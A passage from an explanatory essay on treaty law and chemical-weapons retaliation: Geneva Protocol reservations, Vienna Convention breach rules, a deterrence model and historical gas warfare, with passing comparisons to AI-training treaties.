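There is still a good argument for the rule. If Aldova and Brenland could start alone, Corvia might prefer to stay out and take their customers. If all three must start together, Corvia can't do that, because its refusal would leave the other two unregulated as well. So if Corvia even slightly prefers the treaty to no treaty, it will join. The rule doesn't help if Corvia would rather have no treaty, wants something in return for its consent, or objects to an unrelated article.

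The risk that at least one state fails to ratify grows quickly with the number of states required. If each has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them ratify is about 86 per cent for three states, 77 per cent for five and 10 per cent for 44. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### The forty-four states of the test-ban treaty

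The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it. The negotiators listed the countries that had taken part in the final talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. The list therefore included the five recognised nuclear powers, as well as India, Pakistan and Israel.

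India rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, objecting in particular to the rule that it could not enter into force until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. Pakistan said that it would not sign before India did. By 2012, 36 of the 44 had ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it was matching the United States, whose Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999. Nine of the required ratifications are now missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without a ratification in place, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Some 178 countries have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

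An earlier treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, needed ratification by only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to take effect. The three signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and SIPRI dates its entry into force to 10 October that year. France and China never joined, and both went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The three governments accepted that gap, which the negotiators of 1996 wanted to avoid.

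The 1996 treaty has still had more effect than the Arms Traffic Convention did. Its member states pay for a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which has detected every test North Korea has announced. In the quarter-century after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion. But the treaty's inspectors cannot visit the site of a suspected test until all 44 states have ratified.

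## What the law allows when a rival breaks a treaty

A joining condition does not protect a state against a rival that joins a treaty and then cheats. The state needs a release condition for that or, if it made no reservation, must rely on the general law on broken treaties.

Most of that law is now in the Vienna Convention, which took effect in January 1980. The Convention doesn't govern the Geneva Protocol, because it covers only treaties that states conclude after it binds them. But any rule that would apply without the Convention still applies, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice treated the Convention's rules on breach as largely stating existing custom. It is harder to say how much of this was already custom in 1925.

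### Why objecting to a release condition changes little

Articles 19 to 21 of the Convention govern reservations. Article 19 would allow Aldova to attach a release condition to a ban on using gas, since the ban would still serve its main purpose. But if a treaty were meant to destroy all stocks, a reservation that let Aldova keep a stock for retaliation would probably not be allowed, because it would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

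Suppose Brenland objects to Aldova's release condition. Under article 20, the treaty still takes effect between the two countries unless Brenland definitely states that it should not. Under article 21, the provisions that the condition covers then do not apply between them "to the extent of the reservation". So if Brenland later uses gas, Aldova is free to respond with gas whether Brenland accepted the condition or objected to it. Brenland could prevent this only by refusing any treaty relationship with Aldova, but then Aldova would have no duty to it under the treaty.

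The rules are stricter for small treaties. If only a few states negotiated a treaty, and each agreed to it on the understanding that all would apply the whole text, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. A release condition in a five-power treaty like the Washington gas ban of 1922 might therefore have needed four acceptances, although the Convention treats twelve months' silence as acceptance.

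### Three kinds of duty

A victim's legal options also depend on the kind of promise the violator broke. In *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties*, the British lawyer Fitzmaurice (1959), the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on treaties, used three categories of duty that he had defined two years earlier.

Under a reciprocal duty, states exchange treatment in pairs. If Aldova and Brenland promise to admit each other's inspectors to their gas depots and Brenland refuses Aldova's inspectors, Aldova can refuse Brenland's and keep admitting inspectors from other states.

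An interdependent duty makes sense for each party only if all the others perform it too. Destroying gas stocks is an example, because one country's secret stock can make it dangerous for all its neighbours to disarm.

An integral duty binds each state whatever the others do. Fitzmaurice described its force as "self-existent, absolute and inherent for each party", and cited humanitarian treaties, whose main object is to benefit individuals. A ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers would be an example in arms law, since a soldier's eyesight matters just as much if his own government has broken the rules.

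Fitzmaurice thought that when one party stops performing a duty of the first two kinds, the others may suspend the same duty for as long as the failure lasts. In a treaty with many members, he allowed this only toward the state at fault. A state can refuse inspections by that state alone, but it can't keep its weapons stocks toward one state while destroying them toward the rest. For integral duties, he allowed no such response.

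The same problem arises with reservations. In its 2011 guide, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, the Commission accepted that some duties cannot apply reciprocally because of their nature, the treaty's purpose or the content of the reservation. In those cases, the other parties' duties do not change. If Aldova joined a treaty on prisoners of war but reserved the right to withhold their letters, Brenland would still have to deliver letters to the Aldovans it held.

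Lawyers could class the Geneva Protocol's ban as either reciprocal or integral. Its preamble supports the integral reading. In the text reprinted in the NTI commentary, the ban was to bind "alike the conscience and the practice of nations", which is an odd way to describe a bargain between pairs of states. But the duties apply only between pairs of parties, and France, Britain and the Soviet Union all joined on terms that assumed a right to retaliate. The reciprocal reading is stronger for the treaty as it stood in 1925.

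### Suspending a treaty after a material breach

The Vienna Convention was based on the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966). Article 60 of the Convention has a rule for each of Fitzmaurice's three kinds of duty, though it doesn't use his names for them.

The article applies to a material breach, which means either an unlawful repudiation of the whole treaty or a violation of a rule that the treaty needs to achieve its purpose. If one of two parties commits such a breach, the other can end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more members, there are three possible responses:

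- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, can suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach "specially affected" can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party can suspend the treaty for itself, toward everyone, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party".

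Suppose Brenland has joined the gas treaty along with Aldova and the thirty other states, and then attacks Aldova's troops with gas. Aldova is specially affected, so it can suspend the ban toward Brenland and reply in kind, but it must still observe the ban toward the other thirty. France reserved nearly the same right in 1926. If the same rule applied in 1939, and no other law prevented it, Poland could have answered a German gas attack in kind even without having made a reservation. Zanders reaches the same result by treating the Protocol as a contract.

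Now suppose Brenland has used no gas but has hidden 300 tonnes of it. Suspending the treaty toward Brenland alone doesn't help Aldova, which would still have to destroy its own stock because of its duty to 30 other states. Unanimous agreement would take 31 governments, and any one government friendly to Brenland could block it. Only the third response, in article 60(2)(c), lets Aldova keep its gas without breaching its duty to any other state. A state that had promised to limit AI training would need the same rule for the same reason.

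But that rule applies only if the breach radically changes the position of "every party". Brenland's hidden gas does that to Aldova's position but hardly changes Portugal's. If "every party" is read literally, a treaty with two rivals and thirty distant members might fail the test because of the distant members. It seems better to ask what kind of treaty this is, since article 60(2)(c) refers to the treaty's "character", and one cheat can undo a promise of general disarmament. A government that relied on this reading would still be taking a legal risk, which negotiators can remove by stating in the treaty which violations release which parties.

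The third response is also open to all 31 states. If a dozen of them stopped destroying their stocks, the treaty could collapse because of 300 tonnes. The Convention reduces this danger a little by allowing states here only to suspend the treaty, not to terminate it. Under article 72, a state that suspends a treaty must not obstruct its resumption, so Aldova could probably switch off its destruction plant but not demolish it.

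### The exception for humanitarian rules

Under Article 60(5), none of these options applies to provisions that protect "the human person" in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals against protected people. If Brenland starves its Aldovan prisoners, Aldova may not starve the Brenlanders it holds.

If the exception covers the ban on gas, Poland could not have relied on article 60 to answer a German gas attack. The case for including the ban is that it exists to prevent the terrible suffering gas causes. The case against is that the Protocol mainly protected soldiers in combat, who remain lawful targets for other weapons, and that it contains no rule against reprisals.

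A state with a release condition is in a better position here. Article 60(5) excludes only the first three paragraphs of the article, so the fourth still preserves any provision in the treaty that applies after a breach. A reservation isn't quite a provision in the treaty, but it changes how the treaty's provisions apply to the state that made it, so France would have had a good argument that its right to retaliate survived. If the ban is humanitarian in this sense, the French and British reservations gave those states a right they would not have had under the general law of treaties.

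### Reprisals

When a state suspends a treaty, it no longer has the duty. A reprisal breaks a duty the state still has, but the law excuses the act when its purpose is to make a lawbreaker stop.

In 1935 a research project at Harvard Law School argued that a wronged state had to choose between ending a treaty and continuing to obey all of it. Fitzmaurice thought this view came from private contract law, where a wronged party can go to court. A wronged state often has no court to go to, so international law also lets it keep the treaty in force while withholding some of its own performance.

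A state whose rival breaks a treaty can often withhold the same benefit it was denied. If Brenland refuses Aldova a tariff cut that the treaty promised, Aldova can refuse Brenland the same cut. But if Brenland fails to pay compensation, Aldova may owe Brenland no money that it could withhold, so it would have to break some other promise. Fitzmaurice reserved the term "reprisal" for this second case and set limits on it. The original violation had to be established or manifest, and the victim had to have tried to negotiate. The response had to be proportionate and no more than necessary, and it had to end when the other side resumed performance.

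The Vienna Convention adopted only part of this scheme. It allows suspension for material breaches. Responses to smaller breaches fall under the law on state responsibility, which article 73 expressly leaves outside the Convention.

Fitzmaurice was writing about reprisals without armed force. The law of war also allows reprisals within similar limits, but governments have narrowed what it allows over time. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I to those conventions, adopted in 1977, extends the ban to civilians in general.

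A state without a reservation might have defended a gas attack on enemy troops as a reprisal, provided that it stopped once the enemy stopped using gas. Under a release condition like Britain's, the treaty ban itself no longer applies once the enemy breaks it. As far as the Geneva Protocol was concerned, Britain could then have gone on using gas for ordinary military advantage, without having to show that it was trying to bring the enemy back into compliance.

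| Legal basis | Trigger | Effect | When the duty returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 60, specially affected party | A material breach that specially affects the state | Suspends the duty toward the violator | When the suspension ends |
| Article 60, radical change | A material breach of a treaty such as a disarmament treaty | Suspends the duty toward every party | When the suspension ends |
| Reprisal | An unlawful act by the other side | Excuses a breach of a duty that continues | It never stopped |
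| British-style release condition | Gas or germ warfare by an enemy or its ally | Ends the duty toward that enemy | Not stated |

The release condition is the broadest of the four in two ways. It covers an enemy's allies, including those outside the treaty, and a state can rely on it without having suffered anything itself. A state that adopts it also warns enemies, in a public document, that it means to keep the option of retaliating. But the condition releases a state only toward an enemy, so it would not have solved Aldova's problem with the hidden 300 tonnes.

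### Britain's statement of 1998

When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in January 1998, it stated that it accepted the protocol's rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects on the basis that its enemies would scrupulously observe them too. If an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians in violation of those rules, Britain would consider itself entitled to take measures that the rules would otherwise prohibit.

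The statement is much more restrictive than Britain's reservation of 1930. Britain may take measures against an enemy's violations only after the enemy has disregarded a formal warning, and only the highest level of government may decide to take them. The measures may serve only to make the enemy stop its violations, and they must end when the violations end. They must not be disproportionate or breach the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

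These are the usual limits on reprisals, which Britain wrote into a condition on its consent. They address several gaps in the older reservation, such as how serious a violation must be and how long the response may last. But Britain, rather than an outside judge, decides whether the enemy's attacks were deliberate, and it may go as far as "it considers" necessary. A more basic objection to the statement is that the protocol forbids reprisals against civilians because they have no control over what their government's army does, and a warning to that government does not make them any more responsible.

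### What the Geneva reservations left undecided

The Geneva reservations named no one to decide whether a violation had occurred. The Vienna Convention has a procedure, but it would be of little use in a war. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If one of them objects and the dispute is still unsettled twelve months later, either side can ask for conciliation. The two sides have 60 days to choose four conciliators, who have another 60 days to choose a fifth, and the commission then has twelve months to report. If every step takes its full time, the process lasts about 31 months, and the report is not binding. Under Article 65(5), however, a state that gave no notice can still plead the other side's breach when accused of a violation, so in practice it could retaliate before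 making its case.

Since 1987, the UN Secretary-General has had a mechanism for investigating alleged chemical or biological attacks. According to Zanders, it was set up during the Iran–Iraq War with the Protocol as its legal basis. Its findings could support or undermine a state's claim that a rival's breach has released it from the Protocol, but none of the Geneva reservations requires the state to wait for them.

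The reservations also set no standard of proof. Fitzmaurice's "established or manifest" test is a sensible minimum, but a government under attack may think a violation is manifest when it isn't. Suppose an Aldovan commander mistakes smoke from a burning chemical works for gas, and Aldova replies with mustard gas. Under the plain words of a British-style reservation, Brenland has respected the ban, so Aldova is the first to break it. Brenland can then lawfully use gas, and each government may sincerely believe the other started it. A requirement to warn the enemy first, like Britain's in 1998, would at least give Brenland a chance to explain the smoke.

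It is also unclear whether a small violation releases the other side from the whole ban. One unauthorised gas shell is arguably enough under the British wording, although Britain's enemy could reply that a single disobedient gunner is not its "armed forces". The general law is of limited help because Article 60 defines a material breach by the importance of the rule broken, not by the amount of damage. The Protocol contains little besides the ban, so almost any use of gas would violate an essential provision. Any limit on the response has to come from the proportionality requirement in the law of reprisals, which does not apply to a state that claims it is no longer bound.

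Whether the duty returns after a breach depends on how the reservation's wording is read. Under the standard formula, as the NTI commentary summarises it, the Protocol is to "cease to be binding" toward enemy states whose forces or allies "do not observe" it. "Cease" suggests a permanent end, but the present tense of "do not observe" suggests that the release lasts only while the violations do. The word "enemy" supports a third reading, in which the duty returns with peace because the other state is no longer an enemy. The general law favours a return, since the treaty is expected to resume under both suspension and Fitzmaurice's matching non-performance. A release that lasts only while the violations do also gives the violator a reason to stop, which a permanent release would not.

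The last uncertainty is what customary law forbids. Under article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state no longer bound by a treaty duty must still obey any identical duty under general international law, so a release condition can free a state from the Protocol without making it lawful to use gas. The NTI commentary states confidently only that "the constraints on first use" have become custom, and a rule against first use would leave retaliation lawful. Custom may now forbid all use, because most parties have given up their reservations over the decades. If it does, the surviving release conditions have almost no legal effect.

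Individual soldiers face a separate risk of prosecution. Zanders notes that the Protocol's language helped define chemical and biological warfare as a war crime in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. That crime applies to whoever gives or carries out the order, and a reservation a government made in 1930 would not obviously protect them.

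## Did the threat of retaliation prevent gas warfare?

A release condition could protect soldiers from gas only if the enemy expected retaliation and so never used gas. The wars fought between 1935 and 1988 are a fair test of whether this worked, because some of the countries at risk could have retaliated with gas and others could not.

### When a threat is enough

Suppose Aldova and Brenland are at war, and each decides every month whether to use gas. A country's monthly payoff is T if it alone uses gas, R if neither does, P if both do and S if only its enemy does. Suppose also that T > R > P > S, so each country would most like to be the only one using gas, but both prefer no gas to gas on both sides.

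In a war of one month, Aldova and Brenland would both use gas, because T is better than R and P is better than S. In a longer war, Aldova can hold off using gas but threaten to use it every month once Brenland does. The discount factor, d, is the value of a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if a government is impatient or expects the war to end soon.

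If neither country ever uses gas, Brenland's total payoff is

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

If Brenland uses gas and Aldova takes k months to answer, Brenland gets T for k months and P in every month after that:

[T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d)

Brenland does at least as well by holding back if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), which rearranges to

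dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here T − R is Brenland's monthly gain before Aldova retaliates, and T − P is the drop in Brenland's payoff once Aldova does.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If Aldova retaliates after one month, d must be at least 0.5. If it takes four months, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. If Brenland discounts the future only because the war might end, 1/(1 − d) is the war's expected length in months. Retaliation after one month therefore deters Brenland if it expects the war to last at least two months, while retaliation after four months deters it only if it expects the war to last more than six.

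In the First World War, Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain did not reply with gas until Loos that September, five months later. With k = 5 and the same payoffs, d would have to be about 0.87 for the threat of retaliation to deter. If Aldova has no gas and no way of getting any, k is infinite, dᵏ is zero and no threat can deter.

The legal right to retaliate isn't in the formula, but it could affect how likely retaliation is. If Brenland thinks that Aldova will retaliate with probability q, the condition becomes q × dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the example, with a one-month delay, a 60 per cent chance of retaliation raises the required d from 0.5 to 0.83, and no d is high enough if the chance is below one half. So a reservation might help if it convinced an enemy that a law-abiding government would retaliate.

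A country can also hold back for reasons unrelated to the threat. If its generals think gas would slow their own advance, T is below R and they don't need deterring. The opposite problem arises if one side would gain even from a war in which both used gas. P is then above R for that side, and threatening it with gas in return is useless. (The payoffs in an AI race may differ from those of gas warfare in just this way.)

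### Italy in Ethiopia

Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928 without a reservation. Ethiopia also joined without one, but only in the autumn of 1935, as the Italian invasion began. Both states were therefore fully bound not to use gas against each other when Italian aircraft started dropping mustard gas that December. The aircraft later sprayed it over troops, villages and livestock.

Ethiopia had no gas weapons, so it could not have used the right to retaliate in kind that a British-style reservation would have given it. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, notes that Ethiopia also had too few aircraft to answer Italy's bombing of civilians.

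Italy told the League of Nations that the Protocol did not exclude reprisals and that Ethiopian troops had committed atrocities against prisoners. The timing counts against this defence. Mussolini authorised gas to overcome resistance in a telegram of October 1935, which the historian Angelo Del Boca printed in *I gas di Mussolini* (1996). The best-known atrocity, the killing of a captured Italian airman, came two months later. A release condition would have given Italy a weaker excuse than the law of reprisals, since only gas or germ warfare could trigger it and Ethiopia had used neither.

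### Japan against China and the United States

Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so it had no obligation under it to China, a party since 1929. Morrow dates Japan's first use of gas to July 1937, when the full-scale war began, and adds that China lacked the chemical weapons to match Japan's extensive use.

In June 1942, President Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued to use gas against China, the United States would retaliate in full. Japanese forces used gas in China again after the warning, but the United States did not retaliate. In the formula, q was low because an ally that retaliates invites gas attacks on its own soldiers, which makes its threat harder to believe than the victim's own.

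Japan used gas against Chinese soldiers for years but, apart from isolated incidents, did not use it against American troops. The United States had gas too and could retaliate in kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two countries were the only great powers that had not ratified the Protocol before the Second World War. Neither therefore needed a reservation to keep the option of retaliating.

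Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for American restraint, at least by 1945, when Japan had little ability to strike back at the United States. Robert Harris and Jeremy Paxman report in *A Higher Form of Killing* (1982) that Roosevelt refused a proposal to gas the Japanese garrison of Iwo Jima, which was dug into caves and tunnels.

### The European war

Britain, France and the Soviet Union had reserved the right to retaliate with gas, but Germany and Italy had not. Germany could still have relied on Britain's reservation if Britain had used gas first. Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* (2014) records that Britain, France and Germany also publicly committed not to use gas in the Second World War.

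Churchill made the best-known British threat in a broadcast in May 1942. If Germany used gas against the Soviet Union without provocation, he said, Britain would treat it as an attack on itself and use its air power to spread gas over military targets across Germany. In June 1943, Roosevelt promised full retaliation for gas attacks by any Axis country. In the same statement, quoted in the NTI commentary, he called such weapons "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind", although the United States had still not ratified the treaty.

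The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an American advocacy brief, credits the Geneva Protocol's success in the Second World War to Allied threats, particularly Roosevelt's. Roosevelt's statement can't explain Germany's earlier restraint, because Germany had already gone almost four years without using gas against Britain when he made it. But Germany knew from the start that Britain could retaliate, and there is good evidence that this mattered. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that sensible army officers had rejected gas because Allied air superiority would bring catastrophe to German cities.

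Germany overestimated what the Allies could do. It had developed nerve agents, which are far deadlier than mustard gas, and the Allies had none. When Hitler asked about them in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros advised him that the Allies could probably make them too. The advice was mistaken, but it strengthened deterrence by making the expected retaliation look worse.

Britain's promise not to use gas first was weaker than its public statements suggested. In June 1940, with a German invasion apparently close, General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas against troops landing on British beaches. Churchill agreed that Britain need not wait for Germany to use it first. The British reservation would not have covered this, since it released Britain only after an enemy's violation. The repeated game explains the temptation, because a country that may lose the war within weeks has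 little reason to care about retaliation later.

Churchill raised the matter again in July 1944, after German flying bombs had begun to hit London. He asked his military planners for a cold calculation of whether to "drench" Germany with gas, and dismissed moral objections as absurd. The planners advised against it because they expected gas to hamper the Allied advance through France and provoke German gas attacks on British cities. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way. The threat of retaliation helped to restrain Britain, but so did the planners' doubt that gas would do much good.

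Germany did not use gas in the spring of 1945, and this is the hardest fact to explain with the model. A regime weeks from collapse has a d close to zero, so by the formula no threat of later punishment should restrain it. Speer's evidence partly explains the restraint, since Allied bombers could have retaliated within days. The officers and officials needed to carry out an order to use gas also expected to outlive the regime.

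Restraint was not quite complete. *Order within Anarchy* lists German use against the Soviet Union among a few exceptions, so Soviet stocks and the Soviet release condition did not prevent every attack. Keeping gas ready for retaliation also created a risk of starting gas warfare by accident. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas for use in retaliation. The gas killed Allied sailors and Italian civilians, and General Eisenhower tried to keep the cause secret. Either side could have mistaken the casualties for the result of a deliberate gas attack and responded with gas.

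### Iraq against Iran

Iraq and Iran had both joined the Protocol decades before their war of 1980–88, Iraq with the two British conditions and Iran with none. Iran accused Iraq of using gas within two months of the invasion. Morrow dates the first major violation to October 1983, when Iranian troops were gaining ground along the border, and says outside experts first documented an attack in March 1984. Iraq publicly denied using gas. One Iraqi general swore he had never seen such weapons, but said that if allowed to use them, "I will not hesitate to do so."

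Once Iraq had used gas, its own release condition legally allowed Iran to retaliate in kind, but Iran had no gas when the attacks began. For the first years of chemical warfare, Iraq could expect little response except protests, and the UN Security Council did not condemn Iraq by name until 1986.

According to Morrow, Iran later retaliated with gas on a much smaller scale. Iran has denied this, and the UN's investigators never established it. Even if Morrow is right, the retaliation came too late to deter Iraq, which by then was also using nerve agents. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed thousands of people. The townspeople could not retaliate, and the Protocol's promises between states did not extend to them.

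| Possible attacker and target | Their position under the Protocol | Could the target reply in kind? | Use of gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Ethiopia | Both parties, no reservations | No | Extensive |
| Japan, China | Only China a party | No | Extensive |
| Japan, United States | Neither a party | Yes | Isolated incidents |
| Germany, Britain | Both parties, British release condition | Yes | None |
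| Germany, Soviet Union | Both parties, Soviet release condition | Yes | Rare |
| Iraq, Iran | Both parties, Iraqi release condition | Not at first | Extensive |

In these six cases, the target's ability to retaliate predicts the use of gas far better than its legal position does. But six well-known cases could mislead, since wars in which nobody considered using gas do not become well known for it.

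### What Morrow's data show

Morrow's research covers far more conflicts, with data on the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. The 2007 article on when states follow the laws of war, the 2009 chapters and the 2014 book all test whether belligerents keep their promises because the other side does.

Each case is one state's conduct toward one enemy on one subject, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The nine subjects include gas and germ weapons, civilians, prisoners and bombing. Morrow and a team of assistants scored how serious and frequent the violations were, mostly from histories of each war, and sorted the cases into four levels, from full compliance to none.

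The two sides usually behaved alike. In the main comparison of 1,066 cases, 580 matched exactly, and only 76 were more than one level apart. Fear of retaliation may explain this, but both sides may also have behaved well for reasons of their own, and the figures fit either explanation. The timing of violations is clearer evidence of retaliation, because once one side had committed a first violation, the chance that the other would commit one within five days was almost five in six.

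Gas and germ weapons had the best compliance record of the subjects in the main comparison. Neither side broke the rule in 79 of the 102 pairs of warring states. Of the other 23 pairs, both sides broke it in only nine, and one side alone did in 14, or about 61 per cent. The average gap between the two sides' conduct in those 23 pairs was also wider than for any other subject. This is what one would expect if states mainly used gas on enemies that could not retaliate.

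The 79 pairs are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. Morrow assumed that any state could have acquired gas, so a country without gas counts as having obeyed the rule. When specialist histories reported no use, the team also recorded full compliance. The pairs are also not independent, because a single decision by Germany in 1939 could affect its record against several enemies.

Morrow attributes the good record to commanders' control over gas. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, but a soldier can use gas only if the army issues it. A government can therefore keep its own promise more easily and be surer that an enemy's gas attack was deliberate. A release condition suits gas well because an undisciplined private is unlikely to trigger it.

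The effect of ratification is harder to measure. In the technical supplement, Morrow (2016) estimated how much one side's violations rose with the other's, allowing for influence in both directions. On a scale running up to 16, each extra point of violations by the enemy was associated with about 0.33 points by the state itself. Where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, the figure was 0.65, roughly double. Ratification seems to make retaliation more dependable, which would mean a higher q in the repeated game. But these figures combine eight subjects, and Morrow gives no separate estimate for gas.

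A simpler comparison in the 2009 chapters appears to favour treaties even more. It groups gas with bombing, ceasefires and war at sea, three other subjects over which commanders have most of the control. Both sides fully complied in 59 of 104 pairs (57 per cent) where both had ratified, but in only 44 of 119 (37 per cent) where neither had. Bombing distorts this result because no treaty on it had ever come into force, so all 80 bombing pairs fall in the second group, and both sides fully complied in only 20 of them. Without bombing, both sides fully complied in 24 of the 39 pairs where neither had ratified (62 per cent), a slightly higher rate than where both had.

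Morrow's regressions are stronger evidence because they compare similar subjects with each other. In them, too, violations were rarer where both sides had ratified. But states choose which treaties to ratify, and a government that already intends to show restraint is more likely to join, so that intention may explain part of the apparent effect of ratification.

Under Morrow's theory, ratification is useful because it shows an enemy which governments mean to comply. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book, Chilton argues that pressing reluctant governments to ratify would make this signal less informative. He also found it hard to follow how Morrow tested each prediction, and doubted that a theory developed from the World Wars would explain later conflicts, most of which are fought within states.

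### Military culture and the taboo

Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that fear of retaliation is not enough to explain restraint. He compared how Britain and Germany treated three kinds of warfare in the Second World War: gas, the bombing of cities, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. Both countries had reason to fear retaliation for all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted.

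Legro's explanation is military culture, an organisation's settled beliefs about how to win wars. British air commanders believed in strategic bombing, and German submarine commanders had prepared to attack shipping. Neither country's army had built its plans around gas. Officers who don't believe in a weapon neglect it, and in a crisis they tell their government they aren't ready to use it.

Legro's theory explains where the payoffs come from, which the repeated game leaves out. If an army thinks gas is a nuisance that slows down tanks and exhausts its own men, the payoff for using it while the enemy holds back (T) may be no higher than the payoff for mutual restraint (R). The theory also explains why two enemies could hold back with one weapon but not another in the same war. The rules on submarines were quite clear, and Germany had accepted them in 1936, but Morrow dates its first serious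 violation to the day Britain entered the war.

Culture explains less well why a single army treated two enemies differently. Japan's army held the same beliefs about gas in China and the Pacific islands, but its enemy in the Pacific could retaliate. A culture hostile to gas also doesn't explain why the head of the British army proposed using it in 1940. Morrow disputes Legro's account of bombing as well, and points out in the 2014 book that Germany became unable to retaliate for the Allied air raids.

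Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asked why governments treat gas as a special category. Its cruelty is not an obvious reason, since shells and flamethrowers also kill horribly. Zanders reports that in 1920 the League's military advisers called gas fundamentally cruel, but no more so than certain other methods. Price traces the taboo to a series of political choices, starting with the ban on gas shells in 1899, before any army had used them on a large scale. Each new condemnation made gas more of a separate moral question that governments had to settle themselves rather than leave to their generals.

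The taboo helps explain why Roosevelt refused to use gas when Japan could hardly have retaliated. It also fits how violators behaved afterwards. Iraq denied using gas, and the Italian defence ministry did not admit until 1996 that Italy had used it in Ethiopia. Governments rarely try so hard to hide their use of a weapon they consider ordinary, although some of this secrecy may have come from fear of sanctions rather than shame.

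The taboo does not obviously explain why the violators attacked countries that could not retaliate. Price argues that governments understood the ban partly as a rule among "civilised" nations, which left room for gas in a colonial war such as Italy's. The use of gas in Ethiopia fits both this account and the simpler one that states use gas when the enemy cannot reply in kind. The war between Iraq and Iran is a better test of the two, because neither was a colonial power fighting a people outside the treaty, and Iraq still used gas on an enemy that had none. A taboo is an even less convincing explanation for Germany, which murdered vast numbers of people in gas chambers but did not use gas on the battlefield.

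The three explanations are compatible. If military doubts and moral revulsion lowered T in the earlier example from 5 to 3.5, the required d would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 for retaliation after one month, and from 0.84 to about 0.67 for retaliation after four, so a modest threat would be enough. The capacity to retaliate was probably the main factor in who suffered gas attacks, while culture and the taboo made it easier to deter countries that had retaliation to fear.

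### What the reservations added

Churchill's 1942 threat is the best evidence that a reservation could matter. He promised to retaliate if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. The general law on broken treaties might not have allowed Britain to retaliate for an attack on an ally, but the British reservation did, because it did not require the victim to be British. Britain could therefore make the threat without threatening to break the Protocol.

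The United States had no treaty duty to refrain from using gas, so Roosevelt could make much the same threat without a treaty reservation. Nothing suggests that Germany took Churchill more seriously because his threat was lawful. Germany paid attention to bombers and gas stocks, and Britain could legally have had both without the reservation.

The reservation may have had more influence inside the British government. In 1940, one of Dill's own officers objected that using gas first would lose Britain the moral advantage of keeping its pledges. An official with that concern might also have hesitated to retaliate if the treaty seemed to forbid it, and the reservation made clear that retaliation was allowed. The reservation may also have made joining the Protocol acceptable to Britain and France, though Germany, Italy and Poland joined without one.

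Morrow's statistics can't settle the question. Non-democracies that had made a reservation to a treaty committed slightly more violations than those that had not, while democracies showed no clear difference. But Morrow recorded only whether a state had made any reservation to the treaty concerned, so a promise to retaliate against gas counted the same as a minor objection to an unrelated article. The data do not show whether a state broke the rule its reservation covered, or whether its enemy had read the reservation.

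A clear test would need a state that had gas, suffered a serious gas attack and did not retaliate because it had no legal right to. None of the wars described here involved such a state. Ethiopia and China had no gas to retaliate with, and Iran had a legal right to retaliate years before it was able to.

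## Why later weapons bans removed the right to retaliate

In the wars after 1935, armies mostly used gas on enemies that had none. This gave governments a reason to keep a stock of gas even after promising not to use it first, and the Geneva Protocol allowed them to. When negotiators later set out to abolish germ and chemical weapons, they also had to address the right to retaliate, because a state can't destroy all its gas and still keep some to retaliate with.

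### Why retaliation in kind needs a stockpile

For a while, the United States sought a ban on chemical weapons while keeping the right to retaliate with them. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American chemical weapons stock within eight years of a treaty, provided that the Soviet Union joined. The United States would keep its right to retaliate, and would hold the other 2 per cent of the stock, about 500 tonnes, until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined too.

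Other governments objected that they could claim the same reserve. If Aldova, Brenland and the thirty other members of the invented gas treaty each kept 500 tonnes for retaliation, together they would legally hold 16,000 tonnes. A shell kept for retaliation looks the same as one kept for a first strike, so Aldova would have good reason to fear Brenland's 500 tonnes. Inspection would also be harder, because inspectors would have to count each state's whole stockpile, whereas under a total ban a single gas shell in a depot proves a violation.

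In May 1991 Bush dropped both demands. The United States would give up using chemical weapons "for any reason, including retaliation" once the treaty took effect, and would destroy its whole stock within ten years. Iraq had gas but had not used it against the American-led forces in the Gulf War, which had ended ten weeks earlier. This suggested that a country with enough aircraft could deter a gas attack without having gas of its own.

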